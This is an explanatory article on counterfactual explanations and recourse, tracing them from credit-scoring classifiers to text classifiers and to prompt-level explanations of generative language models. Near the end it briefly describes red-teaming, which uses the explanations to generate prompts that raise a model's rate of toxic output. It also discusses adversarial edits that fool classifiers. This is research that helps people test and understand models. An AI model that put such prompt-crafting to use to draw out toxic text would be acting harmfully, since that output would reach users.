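# Can counterfactual explanations built for tabular classifiers work for language models?

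## Counterfactual explanations and recourse in credit scoring

A counterfactual explanation of an automated decision describes a change to the input that would have led the same system to decide differently. For example, if a bank's software turns down a loan application, the explanation might be that the applicant would have got the loan with an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000. Recourse is a change that a refused applicant can actually make and that would get the application approved. Researchers in computer science and law developed both ideas from about 2017 onwards, largely for systems that score people for credit.

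A credit scoring system is a classifier. It takes a fixed list of facts about a case, called features, and returns a decision or a score. For a loan applicant, the features might be income, debt and years in the current job, stored in a table with one row per applicant and one column per feature. A training procedure produces the decision rule by adjusting numbers inside the program, called weights, until the outputs fit a record of past cases, such as which borrowers repaid. If there is one weight per feature, a lender can see how each feature affects the result. In a neural network, thousands or millions of weights interact, and no single weight has a meaning that a lender could explain to a customer.

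### The definition and its formula

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed explaining such decisions without looking at the weights. Their explanations state that the system returned this score because certain variables had these values, and that it would have returned a different score if those variables had taken other values while all the rest stayed constant. Ideally, the values change as little as possible. Anyone who can run the system on a changed input can check the explanation. The paper proposed these explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, and learn what to change before applying again. The core of the definition has lasted, and *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) still gives the closest alternative input with a different outcome as the usual meaning of the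 term.

Finding the smallest change is a search problem, which Wachter and colleagues wrote as a quantity to minimise:

λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's actual row of features, and x′ is the altered row that the search has to find. The function f is the trained classifier, f(x′) is its score for the altered row, and y′ is the score the applicant would have needed. The first term is the squared gap between those two scores. The second, d(x, x′), is the distance between the two rows, and λ (lambda) sets how heavily the gap weighs against the distance. The search finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then repeats with larger values until the score is close enough to y′. Unlike in training, the weights inside f stay fixed, and the search changes only x′.

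The distance needs its own formula, because a thousand pounds of income and a year of employment have no common unit:

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ

For each feature k, the sum includes the size of the change divided by MADₖ, the feature's median absolute deviation. This is the median distance between people's values for the feature and its median, or middle, value. A large change in a feature that varies widely across the population therefore adds little to the sum.

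Suppose a lender approves a loan when 0.5 · income − debt is at least 20, with both amounts in thousands of dollars. An applicant with an income of 50 and a debt of 10 scores 25 − 10 = 15 and is refused. Raising the income by 10 or cutting the debt by 5 would bring the score to 20. The formula divides each change by the median absolute deviation of that feature. If this is 10 for income and 2.5 for debt, the pay rise has a distance of 10/10 = 1 and the repayment has a distance of 5/2.5 = 2, so the formula selects the pay rise. Many borrowers would find it easier to pay off $5,000 than to earn another $10,000 a year, but the formula scales changes by how much people differ and doesn't account for effort.

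In the same example, increasing λ moves the minimum to a larger raise and a higher score. At λ = 0.1, the minimum is at a raise of 8, which lifts the score only to 19, so the applicant is still refused. At λ = 1, the raise is 9.8 and the score is 19.9.

The distance also adds up absolute changes rather than squared ones, which tends to leave most features unchanged and so gives a shorter explanation. With unscaled squared distance, the nearest approved row combines the two remedies, raising income by 2 and lowering debt by 4, because squaring penalises one large change more than two moderate ones.

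Wachter and colleagues tested these choices on records of law students. A small neural network with 941 weights predicted first-year grades from race, earlier grade average and entrance exam score, and the search looked for changes to these inputs that would make the network predict an average result. With unscaled squared distance, one student's counterfactual had a grade average of 8.4, on a scale that normally ends at 4. With the scaled absolute distance, that student's grade average stayed at 2.7 and the exam score rose from 18.3 to 34.9. For both of the black students among the five examples, the counterfactual also changed their race to white, which exposed the network's dependence on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race played no part, because it includes only some of the facts on which the decision depends.

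### What makes a counterfactual a good one

Later work turned the demands on x′ into a list of properties. A valid counterfactual changes the system's decision. A minimal one changes the input no more than necessary, as measured by the chosen distance; the technical literature mostly calls this proximity. A sparse one changes few features, but it may not be minimal, since a single feature may have to change a lot. *Diversified and Perceptible Counterfactual Examples Leveraging Expert Knowledge* (2026) treats proximity as a requirement and sparsity as an additional property that is often desired. A plausible counterfactual could occur in reality, which rules out a grade average of 8.4 or an applicant who gains a degree and becomes younger. An actionable one changes only what the person can change. Diversity applies to a set of counterfactuals, which should offer different ways to reach the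 same result.

Plausibility is hard to ensure because the search for a minimal change is essentially the same computation that produces adversarial perturbations. These are changes to a photograph that are too slight for people to notice but lead an image classifier to assign a different label. The altered photograph is a valid counterfactual and may well be minimal, yet it gives a person no usable reason for the original label. Wachter and colleagues suggested that such images lie slightly outside the space of real images. They concluded that counterfactuals could not reliably serve as explanations for highly structured data, a category that includes text, until researchers could describe that space better.

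*From Search to Sampling* (Garg, Nagalapatti and Sarawagi, 2025) shows that these properties also conflict. A search that minimises distance stops at the decision boundary, the line between refused and approved applicants. In the loan example, it recommends a score of exactly 20. An applicant who follows that advice could still be refused if the lender adjusts the model slightly, and the recommended profile may not resemble any real customer. Moving further into the approved region makes the advice safer and more realistic but requires a bigger change. Garg and colleagues therefore train a generator on pairs of applicants. Each pair matches a refused applicant with a real one whom the classifier confidently approves, and closer matches are more likely to be chosen.

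*Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations* (Mothilal, Sharma and Tan, 2019) introduced DiCE, the standard tool for generating diverse counterfactuals. DiCE looks for several counterfactuals at once. It minimises their average shortfall in score plus their average distance from the applicant, minus a reward for being different from each other. The reward is the determinant of a matrix whose entry for any two counterfactuals is 1/(1 + the distance between them). For two counterfactuals, the determinant is one minus the square of their entry, so the reward is 0 if they are identical. The pay rise and the repayment are 3 units apart by the distance used above, so their reward is 1 − (1/4)², or about 0.94.

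Unlike the original method, DiCE also lets users set a permitted range for each feature or list the features that can change. It replaces the squared gap with a penalty that falls to zero once the score clears the threshold by a margin, because an applicant needs an approval, not an exact score. Mothilal and colleagues used four datasets covering bail, income and credit to test how much the generated examples reveal about the model. They used a simple rule that copies the decision of the nearest generated example. Around a given case, the rule matched the model's decisions about as well as LIME, an established method that fits a simple approximation to the model there.

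### From explanation to recourse

A counterfactual describes features that would lead to approval, but the applicant may have no way of acquiring them. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, therefore search over actions. They define recourse as a person's ability to obtain the desired outcome from a fixed model, and they look for the easiest action a, from the set A(x) of things that a person with features x can do, such that f(x + a) is an approval. The set A(x) excludes impossible changes, such as becoming younger, losing a doctorate or holding a fractional number of credit cards.

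Their method covers linear classifiers, which multiply each feature by a weight and add up the results, as the loan rule above does. For these classifiers, the search becomes an integer program, in which yes-or-no variables pick one permitted change per feature from a grid. Standard solvers can either find the easiest action or prove that no permitted action works, and they took under a tenth of a second in these experiments. Suppose the applicant's income is fixed and they can repay at most 3 of the debt. The best score they can reach is then 18, and the solver proves that they have no recourse. The earlier kind of search can't prove this, because it may miss an action that works.

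With such a certificate, an auditor can count the people who have no recourse under a model. Ustun and colleagues trained a series of models on credit card records for 30,000 people. The models differed little in accuracy, but some gave everyone recourse and others did not, because of a feature recording whether a person had ever defaulted, which nobody can undo. Replacing it with a record of recent defaults would restore recourse. In a second experiment, they left people under 35 out of the training data. The median young adult then had to shift some feature by at least 66 percentiles of the population to win approval, compared with 14 under a model trained on all ages. The proofs do not apply to non-linear models. One can still find useful actions by approximating a curved boundary with a straight one near the applicant, but failure to find any no longer shows that none exists.

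Adding an action to a row of features also assumes that the other features stay the same. *Algorithmic Recourse* (Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera, 2020) shows what goes wrong when they don't. In its example, a lender approves a loan if salary plus five times the bank balance reaches 225,000 dollars. The applicant earns 75,000 and has 25,000 in the bank, which gives 200,000. If only one feature changes, the applicant needs a salary of 100,000 or a balance of 30,000. But if people save 30 per cent of their salary, a raise to 85,000 also brings the balance to 28,000 with no further effort, and 85,000 + 5 · 28,000 is 225,000. By the paper's measure, that raise takes about half the effort of building up the balance directly.

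The calculation uses a structural causal model, a set of equations that state how each feature arises from the features that cause it plus a remainder specific to the person. The first step is to infer the remainder from the facts. Since 30 per cent of 75,000 is 22,500, this applicant holds 2,500 more than the savings rule predicts. The second step is to set the salary to its new value, and the third is to recompute everything downstream while keeping the remainder, which gives savings of 25,500 + 2,500 = 28,000. The causal approach minimises the effort of the action and uses the model to work out the consequences. It also distinguishes whether a person can set a feature directly from whether the feature can change, which feature lists tend to merge. A credit score is not actionable, because nobody can set their own score, but it does change when salary or savings change.

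Changing one feature can change others, which can make advice fail as well as make it easier to follow. A farming team told to move its rice paddy uphill for a better yield also gets colder air, so the predicted yield may not improve. Karimi and colleagues prove that acting on a nearest counterfactual guarantees recourse, in general, only if the altered features have no effects on other features. On German credit data, advice that ignored causes required on average 39 per cent more effort from 50 refused applicants than causal advice under one type of model, and 65 per cent more under another. For one man, the advice that ignored causes was to wait six years, while the causal advice was to wait one year and ask for 800 dollars less.

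When an action has downstream effects, a guarantee of recourse generally requires the true causal equations, which nobody has. *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (Karimi, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2020) shows why by constructing two causal models that make the same predictions for every observation and every possible experiment, but different predictions about what would have happened to one particular person. No amount of data can show which model is right. The paper therefore uses probabilities, either by averaging over many candidate equations or by estimating how the action works out for people similar to the applicant. Both methods still require knowing which features cause which.

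### Objections on home ground

In *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019) criticized the use of counterfactuals in credit decisions, along with the short lists of reasons that US law already requires lenders to send to refused applicants. They observe that telling an applicant which feature to change does not specify what to do. "Increase your income" may mean finding a new job, asking for a raise or working longer hours. A new job pays more but resets the length of employment, which the model may also count, so the applicant can follow the explanation and be refused again. Waiting for a raise also lengthens employment, so a smaller raise than the stated one may be enough. The applicant cannot foresee either outcome if the explanation never mentioned length of employment.

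Their second complaint is that the distance depends on the spread of the training data. One year of employment might equal 5,000 dollars of income at one lender and 10,000 at another, and the two lenders would then explain similar refusals differently. In the loan example, if debts in the data had a median absolute deviation of 10 instead of 2.5, the repayment would count as a distance of 0.5 and replace the pay rise as the explanation, even though the applicant and the approval rule had not changed.

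The lender decides such matters. Many counterfactuals are usually available, and it chooses the few that the applicant sees. A lender that offers loans at several interest rates can explain how to qualify for the rate that earns it the most. To choose in the applicant's interest, it would need to know about their health, family and plans, so trying to support their autonomy would mean intruding further into their life. Showing many counterfactuals, or letting applicants try out changes freely, eases this problem but can reveal enough to reconstruct the model, which firms resist. Barocas and colleagues add that models change. Lenders retrain them routinely, and sometimes because borrowers have followed earlier advice. *The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (Avasarala, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) analyses this loop for advice that raises a score without making anyone a better borrower.

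Wachter and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. They acknowledged that their formula treats features as independent, but argued that accurate causal models are hard to build and that an applicant checking a file for errors does not need one. This defence holds for the explanation, because "With this row the model would have approved" is a statement about the model that can be checked by running it. The objections apply to using that statement as advice, which also depends on how the world responds and on who chose the statement from the many true ones.

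### What the method takes for granted

Even the explanation depends on four conditions, which credit scoring meets so easily that they attract little comment. First, the input consists of named features, so it is clear what "change the income and nothing else" means. Second, there is a measure of distance between inputs, which may be arbitrary but gives "smallest change" a meaning once someone has fixed it. Third, the system returns a single decision that is always the same for the same row, so any change in the answer must come from a change in the row. Fourth, it is practical to query the model thousands of times. To find one set of counterfactuals, DiCE evaluates the model at each of up to 5,000 optimisation steps. It also needs the model's gradients, the directions in which small changes to the input raise the score. This takes little computing for a small network on tabular data.

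*Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026) examines whether such conditions hold when the system generates text. Most existing methods assume that the input consists of separate features whose order is irrelevant, but much of the meaning of text depends on word order. The methods also expect a simple output, very often one of a few discrete decisions, while a language model may return a whole document. The model's output may also not be repeatable, so the changed output can appear on the next run even if the input stays the same.

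### What a language model is

A language model is a neural network trained to continue text. The prompt is the text that a user or program gives it, which may include a question, a set of instructions or an entire loan file. The model processes the prompt as tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. It scores every token in its vocabulary, often a hundred thousand or more, as a candidate for the next position in the text, and a standard formula converts the scores into probabilities. The software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. A reply of a few hundred words takes several hundred draws. With further training on examples and ratings of good replies, the model learns to answer questions and follow instructions.

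The temperature setting controls how random the draws are. The software divides every score by the temperature before converting the scores into probabilities. If the two candidate tokens are "approve", with a score of 2, and "refuse", with a score of 1, their probabilities are about 73 and 27 per cent at temperature 1, 88 and 12 at 0.5, and 62 and 38 at 2. At temperature 0 the software always takes the token with the highest score. Even then, replies can vary a little between runs, because large computing systems do not always add numbers in the same order, and this can change which of two nearly tied tokens scores higher.

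At temperature 1, then, a model asked about the same applicant a hundred times would approve the loan about 73 times and refuse it about 27 times. A refused applicant could get an approval if the lender ran the model again. To say that a higher income "would have changed the decision", one has to compare how often the model refuses at each income over many runs.

Many current models also write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, because the prompt asks for it or because training has led them to do so. Each new token depends on all the text before it, so the reasoning becomes part of the input to the answer and can change it. The software also samples the reasoning at random, so two runs on the same loan file may refuse the applicant for different stated reasons, such as high debt in one and a short employment record in the other.

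## Finding an edit that changes a model's classification

A language model that reads an application or a review and returns a single label is the case closest to credit scoring. At temperature 0 the label rarely varies between runs, so a valid counterfactual is still an altered input that gets a different label. Finding one is harder than for a tabular classifier, because each call to a large model takes time and costs money, outsiders often cannot access its gradients, and free text has no columns to change.

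### Table rows written as text

A language model can classify loan applicants without any training on loans. The prompt lists a few dozen past applicants with their features and outcomes, followed by a new applicant whose outcome the model fills in. Researchers call this in-context learning. *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies recourse in this setting. As with ordinary tabular classifiers, the features are named and the distance between rows can be measured. But the classifier is not fixed, because its decision rule depends on the examples in the prompt, so a lender who swaps the examples may also change who gets a loan.

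Dong and colleagues prove that recourse remains well defined for a model far simpler than a commercial one. It has one layer of linear attention, a stripped-down form of the operation with which language models combine information from different parts of the input. It learns from problems in which the outcome is a weighted sum of the features. Its prediction for a new row x is

xᵀ Γ⁻¹ S w

Here w is the vector of true weights, and S is the covariance of the features among the examples in the prompt. Γ is the population covariance plus a correction that shrinks as the training prompts get longer. The prediction is therefore a linear rule with weights Γ⁻¹Sw, so the results on recourse under linear classifiers apply. If the features are unbounded and people can change at least one of them, everyone has recourse. If all the features are bounded and at least one can't be changed, some people may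 have no recourse.

An example with one feature shows how recourse converges to the classical answer. Let the feature have a variance of 1 and a true weight of 1, and let each training prompt contain 20 examples, which makes Γ equal to 1.1. If S is 0.88 for the examples in the prompt, the model behaves as if the weight were 0.88/1.1 = 0.8. An applicant whose feature value is 1 and who needs a score of 2 must raise that value to 2.5, an increase of 1.5 instead of the 1 required under the true weight. As the lender adds examples to the prompt, S approaches 1 and the required increase shrinks to 1.2. It shrinks to 1 only if the training prompts also get longer, which the lender can't control. The general bound also loosens as the number of features grows, so tables with more features need more examples.

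For real models, Dong and colleagues assume that the searcher sees only the model's output label. Their search gives every feature the same starting score, then repeatedly draws a subset of at most five features, favouring those with high scores. A randomised optimiser tries new values for that subset, querying the model each time, to find a small change that produces the wanted label. Features from a subset that succeeds with a small change then get higher scores than features from a subset that fails. The search ends after 150 queries, or sooner if it finds a good enough answer.

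With 32 examples in the prompt, this search found valid recourse for 99 per cent of refused applicants in a credit card dataset when GPT-4o was the classifier, and for 79 to 100 per cent with four smaller models. On a diabetes dataset, it succeeded for only 71 per cent with GPT-4o. Across seven models, the search averaged 27 to 72 queries per applicant on the credit card dataset. A search over all features at once averaged 138 to 150, and its changes were roughly three times as large. DiCE, the tool for diverse counterfactuals, also made larger changes, but it was applied to a separately trained neural network, so the difference doesn't show which search is better.

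The order of the examples can also matter. On records of criminal defendants, the success rate for one small model fell from 100 to 50 per cent when all the examples of one class came first. Success rates and the size of the edits changed little when Dong and colleagues drew new examples at random and searched again. But this doesn't test whether an edit found with one set of examples still works with another, which a refused applicant needs if the lender later changes its examples.

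A language model can also propose the changes while an ordinary classifier makes the decisions. *Agentic Search for Counterfactual Recourse Under Fixed LLM Budgets* (Tabei, 2026) allows 30 calls to a language model per applicant. Each call returns five proposals, each changing up to three features. The classifier checks every proposal that meets the constraints, and each one becomes a branch that later calls can continue from. The search favors branches with high average rewards but adds a bonus for those it has rarely visited. The reward is higher if the classifier is likely to approve the edited row, if the changes are small and few, and if the row differs from earlier finds.

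Over four datasets, Tabei's method found an average of 75 distinct valid counterfactuals per applicant, compared with 21 for DiCE. DiCE's counterfactuals changed about two features instead of four and differed more from one another, and DiCE took one second instead of nearly four minutes. However, DiCE queried the classifier 10,000 times, compared with about 127 times for Tabei's method, so the language model helps most when queries to the classifier are limited.

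### Searching through free text

For free text, researchers usually treat each word or token as a feature and measure the change with the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into the other. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are 600,000 ways to replace one token of a 20-token sentence and about 170 billion ways to replace two. Nearly all of these edits produce nonsense, and the search methods differ mainly in how they avoid it. Most of the experiments explain BERT or RoBERTa, small language models with extra training to output a label, rather than the large models that people chat with.

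The simplest method only deletes words. According to *A Survey on Natural Language Counterfactual Generation* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), Martens and Provost (2014) looked for a minimal set of words whose removal reverses the label. Suppose a classifier reads the review "The movie was dull, predictable, and failed to engage the audience." It scores "failed" at −3, "dull" at −2, "predictable" at −1 and "engage" at +2, and calls a review positive if the total is above zero. The total is −4. No single deletion makes the review positive, and the only pair that does is "failed" and "dull", which leaves a total of +1.

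The explanation is then that the classifier labels the review negative because of those two words. This is short and easy to check, but deleting them leaves "The movie was predictable, and to engage the audience", which nobody would write. A real classifier was trained on little text like that, so its new label may be partly due to the broken grammar. Deletion also can't find counterfactuals that require adding a word. Goethals and colleagues apply the same kind of deletion to prompts that produce longer outputs, which the next section covers.

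Two other methods, MiCE (2021) and RELITC (Betti, Abrate and colleagues, *Relevance-based Infilling for Natural Language Counterfactuals*, 2023), rank the words in a text by their influence on its current label, replace the top few with blanks and put the wanted label in front of the text. A second language model, trained on the same dataset as the classifier, fills the blanks to fit the wanted label. The classifier then labels the results. If any of them gets the wanted label, the next round blanks out fewer words; otherwise, it blanks out more.

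RELITC first blanks out a quarter of the text, about three of the example's eleven words. The refilled review might be "The movie was funny, surprising, and managed to engage the audience", which is positive. The next round blanks out only "failed" and gives "The movie was dull, predictable, and managed to engage the audience". If "managed" scores 0, the total is −1 and the review is still negative. The third round blanks out two words and gives "The movie was funny, predictable, and managed to engage the audience", which is positive. This counterfactual changes the same two words that deletion removed, but it reads like a review.

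MiCE fills blanks from left to right. RELITC starts with the blank the second model is most certain about, so that more of the sentence is in place when it fills the harder ones. Both need training for each dataset. Wang and colleagues add that methods of this kind produce little variety, because they can change the text only where the blanks are.

In Polyjuice (2021), the user supplies a sentence and a code for the type of edit, such as "negation", and a language model trained on pairs of sentences returns a variant of that type. Polyjuice doesn't use the classifier to generate the variant, so the classifier may well give it the same label as the original.

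Gilo and Markovitch (2024), in *A General Search-Based Framework for Generating Textual Counterfactual Explanations*, search a tree in which each branch adds one edit. An edit can delete a word, insert one, or replace one with a word typical of the wanted class. The search expands the text with the lowest weighted sum of its distance from the original and its shortfall in the classifier's confidence. At first only the shortfall counts, so the search quickly finds a valid counterfactual. Later rounds give distance more weight to find a closer one. In one example, the search changed "this beautifully animated epic is never dull" to "this beautifully animated epic is never entertaining".

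On single sentences from business reviews, this search changed about 15 words per hundred, compared with 69 for Polyjuice. But longer texts have many more possible edits at each step. On reviews of up to 256 words from the same source, the search changed 56 words per hundred, while MiCE changed 27.

The newest approach is to ask a large language model for a rewrite by giving it the text, its current label and the desired label. This requires no training and no access to the classifier. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), the same model that had classified the review about the dull movie was prompted to rewrite it with minimal changes. It returned "The movie was engaging, enjoyable, and pleasantly surprising." This rewrite is seven word edits away from the original, compared with two for the refilled version. Wang and colleagues found that rewrites of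 long inputs were sometimes invalid, cut short or reduced to a summary.

### Valid edits and fluent edits

In *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, McAleese and Keane (2024) compared five methods on two BERT classifiers, using 1,000 texts for each. One classifier labelled film reviews as positive or negative, and the other predicted whether a sentence answers a question. Two of the methods use the classifier's gradients to replace words. HotFlip picks the replacements that should change the score most, while CLOSS considers only replacements that a language model predicts are likely in that position. The other three were Polyjuice, prompting GPT-4 for a rewrite directly, and prompting it to list important words before rewriting.

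| Method | Reviews: flip rate | Reviews: similarity | Reviews: perplexity | Questions: flip rate | Questions: similarity | Questions: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip | 63% | 0.86 | 653 | 88% | 0.92 | 132 |
| CLOSS | 96% | 0.75 | 489 | 99% | 0.95 | 102 |
| Polyjuice | 35% | 0.53 | 139 | 39% | 0.69 | 80 |
| GPT-4, direct | 88% | 0.70 | 277 | 42% | 0.77 | 69 |
| GPT-4, words first | 85% | 0.72 | 312 | 26% | 0.85 | 80 |

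Similarity is 1 for an unchanged text. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model, here GPT-2, predicts a text. A perplexity of 100 means that GPT-2 predicted the tokens, on average, only as well as if each were one of 100 equally likely options, so lower values suggest more natural text.

CLOSS produced valid counterfactuals most often on both tasks, but GPT-4 and Polyjuice wrote more natural text. Word replacement is not always more reliable, since GPT-4 beat HotFlip on film reviews. Any reader can spot the words that express sentiment. It is much harder to guess which words a classifier uses to decide that a sentence answers a question, and gradients helped most on that task. *CEval* (2024), a benchmark for these methods, reports the same trade-off between flipping labels and writing natural text.

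Nguyen, Seifert and Schlötterer (2025), in *Guiding LLMs to Generate High-Fidelity and High-Quality Counterfactual Explanations for Text Classification*, tried to get both by giving the writer model information about the classifier. In one version of their method, the prompt lists the quarter of the text's words that most influence the classifier. Another version generates several rewrites, runs the classifier on each and keeps the closest one that changes the label. They tested both versions on pairs of sentences, where the classifier decides whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. Without guidance, Llama 3.1 had a flip rate of 45 per cent. Listing the influential words lowered it to 40 per cent, partly because writer models often swapped those words for synonyms. Choosing among ten rewrites instead raised it to 84 per cent, close to MiCE's 85, and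 the text was more fluent and closer to the original than MiCE's.

If every rewrite of every pair had a 45 per cent chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed for 99.7 per cent of pairs. The actual figure was 84 per cent. All ten attempts failed for about one pair in six, so the failures cluster on particular texts. Newer models may write better candidates, but unless they can query the classifier, their edits are still guesses about where its decision boundary lies.

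Nguyen and colleagues also tested whether the rewrites follow the classifier or the usual meaning of "positive" and "negative". They trained a classifier on film reviews with the labels swapped, so it labelled most hostile reviews positive, and gave the writer an example with swapped labels. If the writer ignores the example, it tries to make a hostile review "negative" by making it more hostile, and the classifier still labels it positive. With the list of influential words, Llama's flip rate fell from 94 per cent for the normal classifier to 28 per cent for the swapped one. With the choice among several rewrites, it fell from 99 to 76 per cent. A fluent rewrite may therefore be a valid counterfactual mainly because the classifier's labels happen to match common sense, and the words that the writer changes are weak evidence of which words the classifier relies on.

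In *Natural Language Counterfactual Explanations in Financial Text Classification*, Dobiczek, Altmeyer and Liem (2025) compared RELITC, Polyjuice and PPLM, which steers a language model's internal state towards the target class. They used a classifier that labels sentences from the US central bank as hawkish (favouring tighter policy), dovish (favouring looser policy) or neutral. RELITC reached the target label for 74 per cent of sentences, PPLM for 51 per cent and Polyjuice for 34 per cent. Lay readers rated the fluency of RELITC and Polyjuice at about 3.4 out of 5 and that of PPLM at 2.9. Yet PPLM had by far the best perplexity, the standard automatic measure of how natural a text is, which casts doubt on that measure.

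Central bank employees rated the plausibility of a sample of edits based on only five of the sentences. No method averaged more than 2.5 out of 5. RELITC's edits were the most fluent, but the experts complained that it inserted technical terms that were factually wrong or contradicted the rest of the sentence. Polyjuice, which uses fewer such terms, scored slightly higher on plausibility. The sample is too small to rank the methods, but the experts identified a kind of error that lay readers could easily miss.

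### Counterfactual or adversarial example

Small edits to a text can fool a classifier, just as slight changes to a photograph can, and HotFlip began as a method for attacking classifiers this way. Suppose that misspelling "dull" as "dulll" makes a classifier label a negative review positive. Although this edit changes the label, nobody would conclude that the original review was labeled negative because "dull" was spelled correctly. The edit has found a weak spot where the classifier labels unusual text arbitrarily. Tabei, citing Pawelczyk and colleagues (2022), calls this the adversarial trap.

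McAleese and Keane distinguish adversarial attacks from counterfactual explanations by their purpose. Attackers want changes that people don't notice, while explanations need changes that are noticeable, realistic and easy to understand. Researchers can't tell the purpose from the edit itself, so they need a test. Gilo and Markovitch discard any text that is much less likely than the original under a language model, with a limit of 1.5 times the original's loss. This should remove most misspellings and nonsense, but it won't remove a fluent edit that keeps the meaning, such as replacing "movie" with "film", even if that edit flips the label.

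Another test is to get a second label for the edited text. Wang and colleagues report that some researchers get it from human annotators or from a vote among several other models. If people also call the edited review positive, the edit changed what the review says. If only the classifier changes its label, the edit may be adversarial.

However, this test also rejects some of the most useful counterfactuals. Betti and colleagues point out that a classifier is probably unfair if it gives different labels to two texts that differ only in the identity group they mention. A human annotator would give both texts the same label, so the test would treat this evidence of discrimination as an adversarial example. Making the same replacement in many texts can help to tell them apart, because a bias against a group should change the labels of many texts, while a quirk of one sentence usually won't.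 The result still depends on whether the replacement changed only the group, which is much harder to ensure in a sentence than in a table.

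## Explaining a generated response rather than a label

When a language model writes an article, almost any edit to the prompt changes the output, and so does running the same prompt again. A counterfactual explanation therefore has to specify which change in the output counts. Goethals and colleagues propose prompt-counterfactual explanations, which identify the parts of a prompt that lead the responses to show a chosen characteristic, such as toxic language.

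### Four obstacles and the answers to them

A language model produces text rather than a decision, so Goethals and colleagues add a classifier that scores each response for the characteristic being explained, such as politeness. They treat the language model and the classifier as one system that takes in a prompt and returns a score, which is much closer to a credit model. The classifier's only input is the response, so a hostile prompt with a polite reply counts as polite.

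The user divides the prompt into elements, which can be words, sentences or whole documents, and keeps them in their original order. Goethals and colleagues mostly replace a removed element with underscores, which show the model that something is missing. The user can also delete or paraphrase an element, and the choice can affect which explanations the method finds.

The remaining obstacle is that a language model can respond differently to the same prompt, so a single response cannot show that an edit worked. The method therefore generates many responses to each version of the prompt and combines their scores into one number. An explanation is a set of prompt elements whose removal moves that number across a threshold.

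In one example, GPT-2 generated 100 stories from the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog". A classifier scored many of them as negative and some as positive, with an average below zero. Removing "horrible" from the prompt raised the average above zero, so the counterfactual explanation is that the stories would have been positive on average without that word. Quite a few of the new stories were still negative, so a user who wanted very negative stories to be rare would have needed a different explanation and might not have found one.

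### How the algorithm works

The algorithm first generates and scores a batch of responses to the original prompt. If the combined score does not exceed the threshold, there is nothing to explain. Otherwise, the algorithm masks each element in turn and scores a new batch. Any element whose masking lowers the score enough is an explanation by itself. The algorithm then tries pairs of the remaining elements, then larger sets, starting with those whose members had the lowest scores. In the experiments, it stopped after five explanations or 60 seconds.

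For example, when one model wrote ten articles from the headline "IMF warns of ongoing inflation risk to global economy", a classifier labelled all ten right-leaning. Masking "economy" in the headline reduced the count to zero. Masking "IMF" and "warns" together did the same, although neither was enough alone. Once the algorithm finds a set of words that works, it drops all larger sets that contain it. This is a weaker requirement than finding the smallest counterfactual, since one prompt can have both a one-word and a two-word explanation.

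### Three case studies

Goethals and colleagues tested the algorithm on two small open models, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and OLMo 2 with 1 billion. The last two columns show averages for Llama and OLMo, respectively.

| Characteristic | Element | Combined score | Responses per version | Threshold | Explanations per prompt | Elements per explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning articles | Word | Share of articles | 10 | 5 in 10 | 3.06 / 4.77 | 1.12 / 1.04 |
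| Toxic text | Word | Share of responses | 100 | 5 in 100 | 5.00 / 4.43 | 1.08 / 1.15 |
| Negative stories | Sentence | Average negativity | 10 | 0 | 2.47 / 2.40 | 2.16 / 2.22 |

In the political study, the models wrote articles to go with real headlines, and a classifier labelled each article left, centre or right. Goethals and colleagues chose, arbitrarily, to explain the right-leaning articles. They picked out 20 words that appeared in the explanations unusually often relative to their frequency in the headlines, then tested them on headlines they had not yet analysed. The 100 headlines with the most of these words led OLMo to write right-leaning articles 49.8 per cent of the time, compared with 38.3 per cent for 100 random headlines. This is the best evidence that the explanations carry real information, because the words predicted the model's behaviour on new prompts. Replacing the words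 with synonyms, such as "legal case" for "lawsuit", lowered the figure from 49.8 to 31.4 per cent. Some of that drop may come from rewording itself, since the study did not replace other words for comparison.

For toxicity, Goethals and colleagues ran 1,000 prompts from a standard test set and explained those that most often led to toxic text. They then used the explanations in red-teaming, the search for prompts that make a model misbehave. GPT-4o mini wrote new prompts around five random words. OLMo's responses were toxic 3.0 per cent of the time when the words came from explanations and 2.3 per cent when they came from anywhere in the most toxic prompts. The rate for the original test set was 0.6 per cent. If each of the first two figures averages 100 prompts, as the description suggests, the standard error of the difference between them is about 2 percentage points, so the 0.7-point gap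 is no evidence that the explanations helped.

The story study had a similar result. Paraphrasing the sentences in the explanations lowered the average negativity of OLMo's stories from 0.39 to 0.28, while paraphrasing the same number of random sentences lowered it to 0.31. This comparison is less clear than it could be because the random sentence was also part of an explanation in about a third of cases. For a prompt about the death penalty, one of the explanations was the instruction "Finish the following story." Masking it lowered Llama's score from 1.00 to 0.00. This is a valid counterfactual, but it doesn't show what made the story negative, because without the instruction Llama may not have been writing a story at all.

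### Cost and false explanations

Goethals and colleagues say the method takes a lot of computation, but they do not count the generations or estimate how often it wrongly identifies a word that has no effect as the cause. With a 20-word prompt and ten responses per version, testing the original and the 20 versions with one word masked takes 21 × 10 = 210 generations, each a whole article or story. If no single word works, testing all 190 pairs takes another 1,900 generations, and testing all 1,140 triples takes another 11,400.

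Ten responses are also too few to accurately estimate the behaviour rate, which is the share of repeated responses to one prompt that show a given behaviour. If the rate is 0.6 and masking a word has no effect, the binomial distribution gives about a 17 per cent chance that 4 or fewer responses in a new batch of 10 will show the behaviour. Over 20 words, that gives about three false one-word explanations per prompt. At a behaviour rate of 0.8, the chance is under 1 per cent for each word.

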